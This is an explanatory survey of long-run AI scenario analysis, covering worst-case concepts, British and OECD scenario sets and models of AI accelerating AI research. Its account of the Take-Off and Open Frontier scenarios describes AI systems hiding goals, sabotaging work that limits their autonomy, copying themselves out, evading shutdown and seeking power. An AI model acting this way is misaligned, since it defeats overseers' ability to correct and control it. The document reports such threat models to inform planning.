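# Long-run scenarios for advanced AI and how to weigh the worst case

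## Scenarios, forecasts and the meanings of "worst case"

Long-run scenario analysis of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how the technology could change the world over years and decades, and what people should do now without knowing which changes will come. Governments, research institutes and think tanks practise it. They borrowed most of their methods from older fields, chiefly military planning, the energy business and climate science, and added a few of their own, such as mathematical models of AI systems that speed up AI research.

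The subject raises three questions: what could happen, which outcomes are worst, and how much the worst should count in decisions made today. Answering one does not settle the others. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they weigh security risks against innovation differently. People also disagree about how bad each outcome would be, and better data will not settle whether extinction is worse than a permanent dictatorship.

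### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date attached. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, which planners use to test their plans.

A couple want to buy a house on a low-lying coast. "There is a 5 percent chance that seawater gets into the ground floor within ten years" is a forecast. If the forecaster gives the same estimate for a few hundred houses, anyone can check it ten years later, when about one house in twenty should have flooded. A scenario describes a possible course of events without claiming that it will happen. For example, a storm breaches the sea wall in 2045, the council declines to rebuild it, and insurers stop covering the street. The couple can use this scenario to work out whether they could bear the loss or would rather live up the hill. A scenario fails if its parts contradict each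 other or if it leaves the couple no better prepared, but not merely because it never comes true.

Asking for the probability of a full scenario is often unhelpful, because every added detail lowers it. If a scenario fixes six independent drivers, each with two equally likely outcomes, its probability is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64, and so is the probability of every other combination. The planner wants to know whether the plan would still work in futures of roughly that kind.

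One forecast about AI comes from a 2023 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, instead presents five scenarios for the year 2030. In one of them, Take-Off, leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, the United States and China race each other at the expense of safety, and the systems turn out to have concealed goals of their own. The office says its scenarios are "not predictions" and declines to estimate how likely each one is.

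Scenario writers have long defended their refusal to assign probabilities. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recounts how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000. Critics pressed the scenarios' writers to name the most likely one. The writers answered that any such label would mislead, partly because people react to what they read about the future and so change it. This is a good reason to leave out probabilities when a planner is looking for weak points in a plan. It is a much weaker reason when the planner has to divide a fixed budget among five scenarios, because any division implies some weighting.

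Sarma and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend treating forecasts of advanced AI as defence planners treat forecasts of a war over Taiwan, by preparing while still disagreeing about the probability. They also criticise the form of the forecasts, because a minister learns little from a 20 percent chance of some event without an estimate of how acting would change that figure.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

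How reliable a probability is depends on the evidence for it. An insurer can tell the couple how often houses like theirs burn down, because thousands of similar houses have stood for decades and some have burned. Multiplying that probability by the consequence of a fire gives the risk in the narrow sense. It is harder to assign probabilities to sea level in 2090, which depends on future emissions and on how fast the polar ice sheets break up, a process scientists have low confidence in their account of. The IPCC uses the term "deep uncertainty" when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes.

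The same contrast appears within AI. A company whose chatbot answers a million similar questions a month can count the wrong answers and predict next month's total. Nobody has comparable data on whether an AI system more capable than its makers would accept correction from them. Researchers disagree about the mechanism and the probability, and some also disagree about what a good outcome would look like. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger.

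The Government Office for Science goes further and says that collecting more data cannot resolve this sort of uncertainty. That seems too strong, since the climate researchers mention cases in which scientists did reduce a deep uncertainty. The practical problem is more often that the data arrive after the decision.

### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

Scenario writers also need terms for how far they are willing to depart from what they expect. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, sorts futures by how a person judges them now. A possible future might happen, perhaps only if people learn things that nobody yet knows; his example is warp drive. A plausible future could happen given how people currently understand physical laws and social processes. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because present trends lead to it. Every probable future is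 also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferable futures, which somebody thinks ought to happen, can fall into any of these classes.

The labels record judgements that can change. In Voros's account, the Moon landing began as a preposterous idea and passed through most of the classes before it happened. Something similar has happened with AI. In 2026, a British government office treats it as plausible that misaligned AI systems will hold significant control over critical infrastructure in 2030. Voros adds that some futures lie outside the scheme because nobody has thought of them, and no set of scenarios can cover those.

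### The terms, and the state of AI in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Writers use different thresholds for AGI, and the expected date depends on the threshold. The survey that gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas a system could count as an AGI by matching ordinary workers.

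Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and most of the debate about it concerns speed. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, calls a takeoff discontinuous if a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. Some analysts expect the transition to take years.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In the Take-Off scenario, the systems develop hidden goals during training that nobody meant to give them. If a criminal gets a system to write malware, the problem is misuse instead, because the system does what its user wants.

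By late 2026 the best AI systems carry out long stretches of well-defined work on their own but do much worse where nobody can check the result quickly. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures them by time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes about half the time. On METR's figures, as reported by the Government Office for Science, the horizon for software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. METR's researchers published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated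 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also examined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from August to October and estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from the public version, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Time horizons also need careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI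 are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real work its models finish with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

People who argue about AI use "worst case" in at least four senses, and they often switch between them without noticing.

The first meaning is the worst outcome anyone can imagine. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, an essay on a website about s-risks (risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far), uses "worst-case AI safety" to mean work to avert particularly bad outcomes, as distinct from work to make AI serve human values in general. Probability doesn't affect which outcome counts as the worst imaginable, but it does affect how much effort that outcome deserves.

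Government risk planners use a narrower term, the "reasonable worst case", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) adds that it is "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". For a future pandemic, the register's planners suppose that up to half the population falls ill, and they put the likelihood at 5 to 25 percent over five years. A reasonable worst case is therefore a scenario to which planners then attach a forecast. It is not an upper limit, and the guide says that the share of people who fall ill could be higher. The planners also use "plausible" differently from Voros, for whom a future can be plausible and very improbable, because they exclude cases partly for being improbable.

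By "worst case", statisticians usually mean the bad tail of a probability distribution. They rank outcomes by harm, find the level of harm that has only a 1 percent chance of being exceeded, and report either that level or the average harm beyond it. Both numbers depend on the cut-off, and worse outcomes than either are always possible. Both also require a distribution that people trust. The climate researchers cite the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 2011 that the tail would dominate any estimate of the costs and benefits of climate policy, and that nobody could measure the tail until it was too late to avoid it. This third sense of "worst case" may therefore be unavailable under deep uncertainty, when people most want to use it.

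Engineers who design against an opponent use "worst case" in a fourth sense. A cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though she doesn't believe this of most messages, because a cipher that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier situations. More generally, the engineer chooses the design that minimizes the greatest harm the opponent could cause with any move within their power. How often a move would occur by chance doesn't matter, because the opponent searches for moves that work, however rare.

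Adversarial worst-case reasoning applies to AI only where something is searching for weaknesses. If a misaligned system is looking for gaps in the checks on it, closing nine gaps out of ten may achieve very little. Training does not search for misaligned systems, so judging it requires knowing how common misaligned results are, and showing that they are possible proves little. Even where the adversarial assumption applies, no design is secure against an opponent with unlimited powers, so the engineer still has to judge which powers are plausible.

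The four answers can differ widely for an AI-assisted attack on a city's water supply. The British register now includes a cyber attack on water infrastructure. According to the guide, AI can automate and speed up such attacks and let less skilled people attempt them.

- Someone who wants the worst imaginable outcome keeps asking what would make the story worse, and ends with a misaligned superintelligence that shuts off water, power and communications everywhere as a step towards removing humans from control for good.
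- The worst plausible outcome is more like the long outage that the guide describes, in which hundreds of thousands of people lose their supply, or the loss lasts for weeks or months, the tankers cannot keep up, and officials consider moving people out. Some of the register's new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* relates.
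- An analyst at the water company simulates 10,000 years of attacks and reports that in the worst 1 percent of them an average of 60,000 customers lose water for five days. (These numbers are invented.) The weak point is that the analyst fitted the model to attacks by human crews working at human speed.
- The control engineer supposes that the attacker already has a staff password and an AI that tries every command the system accepts. If some sequence of commands can push the chlorine dose to a dangerous level, she fits a mechanical limiter that software cannot override. She never estimates the probability of the attack.

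Each answer supports a different purchase: research on controlling advanced AI, a fleet of tankers, an insurance policy, or a limiter. Each also calls for a different response to the complaint that the case is far-fetched. Planners exclude far-fetched versions when they build a reasonable worst case, so the complaint, if true, rules that case out. The analyst can answer that the tail consists of rare events and that the simulation already accounts for their rarity. The engineer can answer that an intelligent attacker will look for far-fetched moves. The person worried about a superintelligence has no count of past cases and, so far, no opponent to point to, and has to argue that a harm so large deserves attention even if nobody can pin down its probability.

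## Building a set of scenarios from uncertain drivers

Scenario writers have no past cases of superintelligence to draw on, so many of them begin with drivers, the forces that shape the future, such as how fast AI improves or how well the major powers get along. They pick out the drivers that are both very important and unpredictable, called critical uncertainties, and combine different outcomes for each into a few contrasting futures. The British Government Office for Science did this for AI in 2023 and 2026, and has published enough of its method to show at which steps a possible future can be left out.

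### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the first exercise, which the office ran quickly to have results ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Staff used desk research and advice from more than 70 experts to list 27 uncertainties, which they grouped into five: how capable AI would become, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate.

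Some drivers are not on the list because the experts felt fairly sure of them. They expected the leading models to keep improving for the next few years, and a handful of companies to stay at or near the front. The office assumed both in every scenario. That is sensible, since there is little point in using an axis for something nearly certain, but if the experts were wrong about either one, all five scenarios would be wrong.

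For each of the five uncertainties, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Safety methods, for example, either keep pace with AI or lag behind it while organisations build AI into critical systems anyway. Together, these outcomes give 32 combinations. The office calls the two-way split "unrealistically binary" but says it needed the simplification to get down to a manageable number.

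Thirty-two stories are too many to use, and some of them make no sense. The office removed the incoherent ones with morphological analysis, in which the analyst lists every driver with its possible values, compares the values two at a time, and throws out each combination that contains an incompatible pair. This left 13. The experts then voted, and the office kept the five that they found diverse and interesting enough. The vote removed eight futures that had passed the coherence test, without regard to how likely they were. Finally, the office wrote the scenarios, putting back the detail that the two-way axes had left out and working out what would have to happen before 2030 for each end state to come about.

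### A worked example with three drivers

Suppose a planner in a finance ministry cares about three things in 2030: whether AI can do a whole office job or only parts of it, whether firms use it widely or only for a few tasks, and whether many or few office workers lose their jobs. These three two-way drivers give eight combinations.

| | Ability of AI | Use by firms | Office jobs lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
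| 1 | Helper | Narrow | Few | Keep |
| 2 | Helper | Narrow | Many | Strike out |
| 3 | Helper | Wide | Few | Keep |
| 4 | Helper | Wide | Many | Strike out |
| 5 | Replacement | Narrow | Few | Keep |
| 6 | Replacement | Narrow | Many | Strike out |
| 7 | Replacement | Wide | Few | Keep |
| 8 | Replacement | Wide | Many | Keep |

The planner compares the drivers in pairs. Each of the three pairs has four combinations of values, so she has twelve combinations to check. She decides that narrow use cannot go with many lost jobs, because software that firms barely use replaces hardly anyone. That removes rows 2 and 6. She also decides that a mere helper cannot destroy many jobs, which removes row 4 (and row 2 again) and leaves five futures.

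Her first judgement is hard to dispute. The Government Office for Science made the same correction to its own work. Its 2023 scenario about mass job losses scored 3 out of 5 for use, and in 2026 the office raised the corresponding score to 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before that many people lost their jobs. Her second judgement is much weaker. Firms might need three people with AI where they used to need five, and in one of the office's 2026 scenarios, technology and finance firms make significant layoffs even though AI has the lowest possible capability score. If the planner changes her mind, she would need to restore row 4.

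Row 5 should stay, though she might want to strike it out too. In that row, AI can do whole jobs but firms hardly use it. The office generally assumes that more capable AI brings more use, but it concedes that laws, habits or restricted access could keep use low.

When every driver has two possible values, ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of all combinations, so hastily judging one pair impossible would have removed 8 of the British office's 32 futures. The pairwise check also misses conflicts that appear only when three drivers are combined. A developer can release quickly and test thoroughly if it spends a lot, release quickly on a small budget if it tests less, or test thoroughly on a small budget if it takes longer, but it can't release quickly and test thoroughly on a small budget. The writer has to catch this kind of conflict while drafting the story.

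Analysts put up with these weaknesses because six drivers with five values each give 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, too many for any panel of experts to read through, but only 375 pairs of values.

### The British scenarios of 2026

In June 2026 the office adopted a scheme that scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each of six drivers. It separated labour displacement from AI use, since widely used AI need not replace workers. The office says it kept the 2023 method. Four of the five scenarios are reworked versions of old ones, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new.

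| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each score is a position within the range the office finds plausible for 2030. A 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, which write nearly all code. A high score is good for security and cooperation but bad for workers on the displacement axis, so a row's total isn't useful. The scores are also imprecise. For example, the office's list of changes since 2023 gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself gives it a 3.

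The first four scenarios form two pairs, and the scenarios in each pair have the same AI capability, so readers can see how much other factors matter. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and good data run short, the market for AI companies has a correction, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff. Open Frontier has equally limited AI, but anyone can download and modify models nearly as good as the best private ones. Small firms get cheap AI, and criminals get systems that can run hacking campaigns lasting weeks. Even at this capability level, the lowest in the set, AI systems occasionally escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

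In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have led allied countries to adopt common safety standards, humans still check most work, and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and firms automate as much as they can. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and their lost spending wipes out almost all of the growth that AI was expected to bring.

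Take-Off is the darkest of the five scenarios. AI overtakes human experts from 2029, and progress is fast because automated AI research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement. The leading American AI companies have merged into a partnership with their government. The government gets the newest systems first, its closest intelligence allies get limited access some months later, and the public gets access several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. Each side fears that even a small lead would let the other use cyberwarfare to disable its defences.

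In this scenario, the leading system's hidden goals include resisting human control, and it quietly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but incidents look isolated and the fixes look effective. Its reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check. People still sign off the important decisions, but they struggle to understand the system's recommendations and almost always approve them. Meanwhile the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, and a government enjoying record growth in the middle of an arms race is reluctant to switch the system off.

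The story stops there, and at that point the system has not killed anyone. Each scenario covers later events only in a short outlook to 2040. For Take-Off, the office writes that AI systems might go to extreme lengths to keep or gain power, by launching cyberattacks, disrupting critical infrastructure, misusing scientific knowledge or persuading powerful people. In the most extreme case, it writes, humanity's existence could be at stake. It adds that bad actors who get hold of the systems could also cause critical harm.

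The outlooks for the milder scenarios make them look less safe than their 2030 scores. The Transformation Economy scores 4 for security, yet the office warns that a breakthrough to vastly superhuman AI could be imminent, and that humans would probably lose influence as they delegated more decisions, even if the systems stayed secure. Augmented Growth has the top security score, but the office warns that dangerous systems could still spread because the world cannot reliably enforce its standards. Slow Burn might leave institutions unprepared for a later leap. Ranking the five scenarios by their 2030 scores therefore compares only their starting points, and some that score better could lead to the same outcome as Take-Off.

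### Other ways to divide up the possibilities

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), varies only the pace of AI progress. Its scenarios fall into four classes, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper describes each class with nine indicators, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a five-point scale where 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven indicators by 2030 and 4 on the two physical ones.

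Capabilities may advance unevenly, so each class also has two variants. In one variant of the stalled future, AI is excellent at coding and mathematics but cannot complete longer projects. One variant of the accelerating future is superintelligence. The British scenarios have only one capability profile for each of three speeds.

The range also starts lower than the British one, which doesn't include a stall. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that if progress stalled, AI in 2030 would complete software tasks of about four hours with a 50% success rate, double the level they started from. They used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, when they published, METR's figure was already 12 hours. Progress could still plateau, but from a higher level, so the bottom of a published range can go out of date as fast as the top.

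The OECD credits the paper with contributing to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large international review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That review also treats anything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030. But Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD team interviewed, and another came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped make the 2026 British scenarios. Hobbs was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed those scenarios. This overlap doesn't make the range wrong, but the three documents are not independent opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

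The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios that range from a new AI winter, a long slump in progress and funding, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The centre chose scenarios that were plausible but different enough from each other to provoke thought. It wants policymakers to find policies that hold up when tested against a range of futures.

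*AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, a study for the G7 by the Canadian think tank CIGI (the Centre for International Governance Innovation), uses four scenarios: flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and AGI. This design is looser because the labels mix two variables. Flat AI and AGI describe how far the technology gets, while the other two describe who leads it. An AGI controlled by one country and an AGI held by several would fall under the same label, though a defence ministry would probably plan for them differently. Separate axes for capability and distribution, as in the British sets, avoid this problem.

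All of these spread several paths across a range, unlike a storyline such as *AI 2027*, which follows one path in detail.

### Counting scenarios tells nobody the odds

Nothing in the method implies that the scenarios in a set of five are about equally likely, though readers tend to assume so. The experts who voted in 2023 were choosing for variety. In 2026 the office gave two scenarios to slow progress, two to continued progress and one to take-off, but that split was an editorial decision and doesn't mean take-off has a one-in-five chance.

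Hobbs and colleagues explain more fully than the British office why they give no probabilities. They say the evidence is too thin to rule out any of the four classes, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. When asked what they expected by 2030, however, those experts described levels of AI that matched progress slowing or continuing, while accepting that the other classes were plausible. Leaving out probabilities avoided false precision but also lost information. It is more useful to tell a minister that most of the experts expect progress to slow or continue, with low confidence, than to present the four classes as equals.

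Even when scenarios come without probabilities, their users weight them. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, it assumed highly capable AI and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, in effect giving Slow Burn and Open Frontier a weight of zero. That may well be right for a department asking how to use advanced AI, but it is a judgement about which futures deserve attention, made after the experts had finished.

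### Whether any set contains the worst case

The choice of axes largely determines which futures a set of scenarios covers. In 2023 the British office had two scenarios with the top score for capability. In one, the most capable models were openly available and unpredictable. In the other, a few companies controlled them, and the safety score was a fairly good 4. The office merged the two into Take-Off in 2026 because they overlapped. Take-Off has tightly controlled systems and the lowest possible score for security, so the set no longer includes a world where anyone can download a system better than human experts, or one where such systems exist and are mostly safe.

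The office explains this pattern in its notes on how the drivers affect each other. It says that higher capability tends to go with narrower access, weaker security and less cooperation, though it hedges most of these links. When all the bad features appear in the same scenario, readers cannot tell from the set which of them cause the harm, or whether better security alone would prevent it.

The drivers leave out some outcomes. No driver in the British sets measures how much suffering a future contains, and the only sign that AI systems might have interests of their own is Take-Off's mention of people who campaign for AI rights. Someone could write a careful narrative for all 15,625 combinations without being led to consider an s-risk. The OECD classes measure only what AI can do. Their superintelligence variant gives the scores and the ways such systems might exceed human abilities, but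 does not describe what happens to people afterwards.

The date a scenario describes matters as much as its axes. Both the British and the OECD scenarios describe the world in 2030, and the office explains that outcomes become much more uncertain towards 2040. That uncertainty is a fair reason to write less about later decades, but not to stop at 2030, because several of the outcomes that people fear most are defined by how long they last. A regime that seizes power with AI in 2029 looks the same in a 2030 narrative whether it falls in 2035 or lasts for centuries. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that their classes could arrive on other timescales, with some experts expecting slow progress until 2030 and human-level AI in later decades. A scenario in which nothing terrible has happened by 2030 could therefore still lead to a terrible outcome later.

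Within those limits, Take-Off comes closest to a worst case. It includes a misaligned system, a loss of oversight and an arms race, and its outlook mentions an existential threat. It resembles a reasonable worst case more than the worst imaginable one, because the office built its axes from extremes it judged plausible and said these were not absolute minima or maxima. Unlike a reasonable worst case in a planners' risk register, it has no likelihood attached. The centre's intelligence explosion is just as fast, but how bad the result is also depends on whose aims the resulting systems pursue.

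Leaving out the British government's own responses, by contrast, makes the scenarios gloomier. The office did this so that officials could test policies against the scenarios, which would be pointless if the scenarios already included those policies. In 2023 it also left out largely benign futures, since most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, and it admitted that a Britain which does nothing until 2030 is implausible. In 2026 it added Augmented Growth for balance and applied the rule less strictly. That scenario depends on shared safety standards agreed by the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, so it is hard to see how the British government could have done nothing.

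Leaving out a government's response makes a scenario worse only if the response would have helped. A frightened government might rush an untested system into its defences, or attack a rival's data centres before the rival pulls ahead. In the British scenarios, other governments can act recklessly, and in Take-Off they do. The British government never makes matters worse, because it takes no new action.

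## Modelling how fast AI capabilities could grow

Of the drivers that scenario writers use, the speed of AI progress most affects which disasters are possible. If AI improves at a steady pace, a company six months behind the leader has a slightly weaker model, and a regulator who needs three years to write a rule can guess roughly what it will have to cover. If three years of progress fit into six months, the same company could be too far behind to catch up, and the regulator would still be consulting on the rule. A misaligned system could also go from too weak to do much harm to too strong to stop between two safety reviews. Faster progress leaves people less time to prevent these harms, though it doesn't cause them.

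### Good's argument and the research loop

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI capabilities could grow extremely fast. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, the argument requires only a research process in which each round of improvements makes the next more productive. That process can include people, automated tests and data centres, so no program has to rewrite its own code.

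The weak point is "unquestionably". A better machine may be better at finding the next improvement, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, and research speeds up only if the first effect is larger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for research in general. A simple version is:

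dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × R^λ

A is the level of the software, measured by how much AI capability it gets from a given amount of computing power. R is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up improvement. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software gets better. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the percentage growth rate, R^λ / A^β, so if effort stays constant, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Farming and chip-making have worked like this, with steady progress requiring ever more research.

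Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If doubling software efficiency doubles the research those computers can do, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ − β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β. If λ is smaller, progress gradually slows, even though human labor no longer limits it.

Take β = 1 and λ = 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 87 percent as long as the one before. Small changes in λ matter a great deal over ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient:

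| λ (with β = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115 percent | about 20 years |
| 1.0 | 100 percent | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 87 percent | just under 6 years |

In the last row, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. No real software can do that, so λ and β would have to change along the way. The equation is therefore more useful for judging whether an acceleration can start than for predicting where it would stop.

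A loop that slows down could still be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI software has been tripling each year, and at that pace a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years. Suppose a company hands its research to AI and its research effort immediately rises tenfold, but λ is only 0.8, so growth slows from then on. The thousandfold gain would still arrive in a little over two years. Whether λ exceeds β determines whether an acceleration sustains itself, but a planner may care more about how much progress occurs before the acceleration ends.

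The assumption that research effort rises in step with A is also open to doubt. Research needs experiments that run on chips, and better software does not supply more chips. AI might also be good at only part of the work. If training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even cutting that stage's computing needs to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also cite evidence that improvements in AI software have helped most in very large training runs. If so, many new ideas might have to wait for bigger data centres. Better AI also earns revenue that can buy more chips, which would ease the constraint, although data centres take longer to build than software takes to write.

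### Whether the loop is running in 2026

The most quoted measure is METR's time horizon. For software tasks, it doubled about every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. METR's original estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of forecasters, settled on 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Progress on this measure has clearly sped up, but that is weak evidence for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and the leading companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year. That growth alone could lengthen horizons quickly.

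Figures from the developers bear more directly on the loop. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026. They also report that OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases.

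None of this measures research progress. Lines of code are an input, and a company that can produce code more easily will write more of it. Self-reports are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with the company's Mythos 5 model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering the informal polls and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them.

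METR tested AI models' research output more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Over 82 records, they have made the training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised code from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000 to improve it. The models managed only small gains, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. By then, progress was hard for people too, who needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent gain and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

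Cunningham and colleagues used such data to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so they assumed that a given percentage increase in effort raises efficiency by about the same percentage, which means that λ equals β in the equation. They also estimated that a tenfold increase in software efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. For the loop to continue without more chips or people, those 15 points must therefore increase research effort about tenfold, or by roughly 15 percent for each point.

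Nobody has measured the actual figure. The paper's rough check starts from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI tools. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then, and its engineers later reported working four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is already below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. At that rate, software ten times as efficient would raise research effort less than fourfold.

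The 9 percent is an average, however, and the authors think the return has been rising. If the first eight of those points had added only 1 percent each, the last eight must have added nearly 18 percent each, above the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors say that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The calculation shows that the size of the return matters, but leaves its current value uncertain.

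METR's investigation at Anthropic, published two months after the paper, points to a stronger effect. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that the speed-up was not caused by faster growth in training compute, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. People still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

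METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. The smaller figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look unusually fast.

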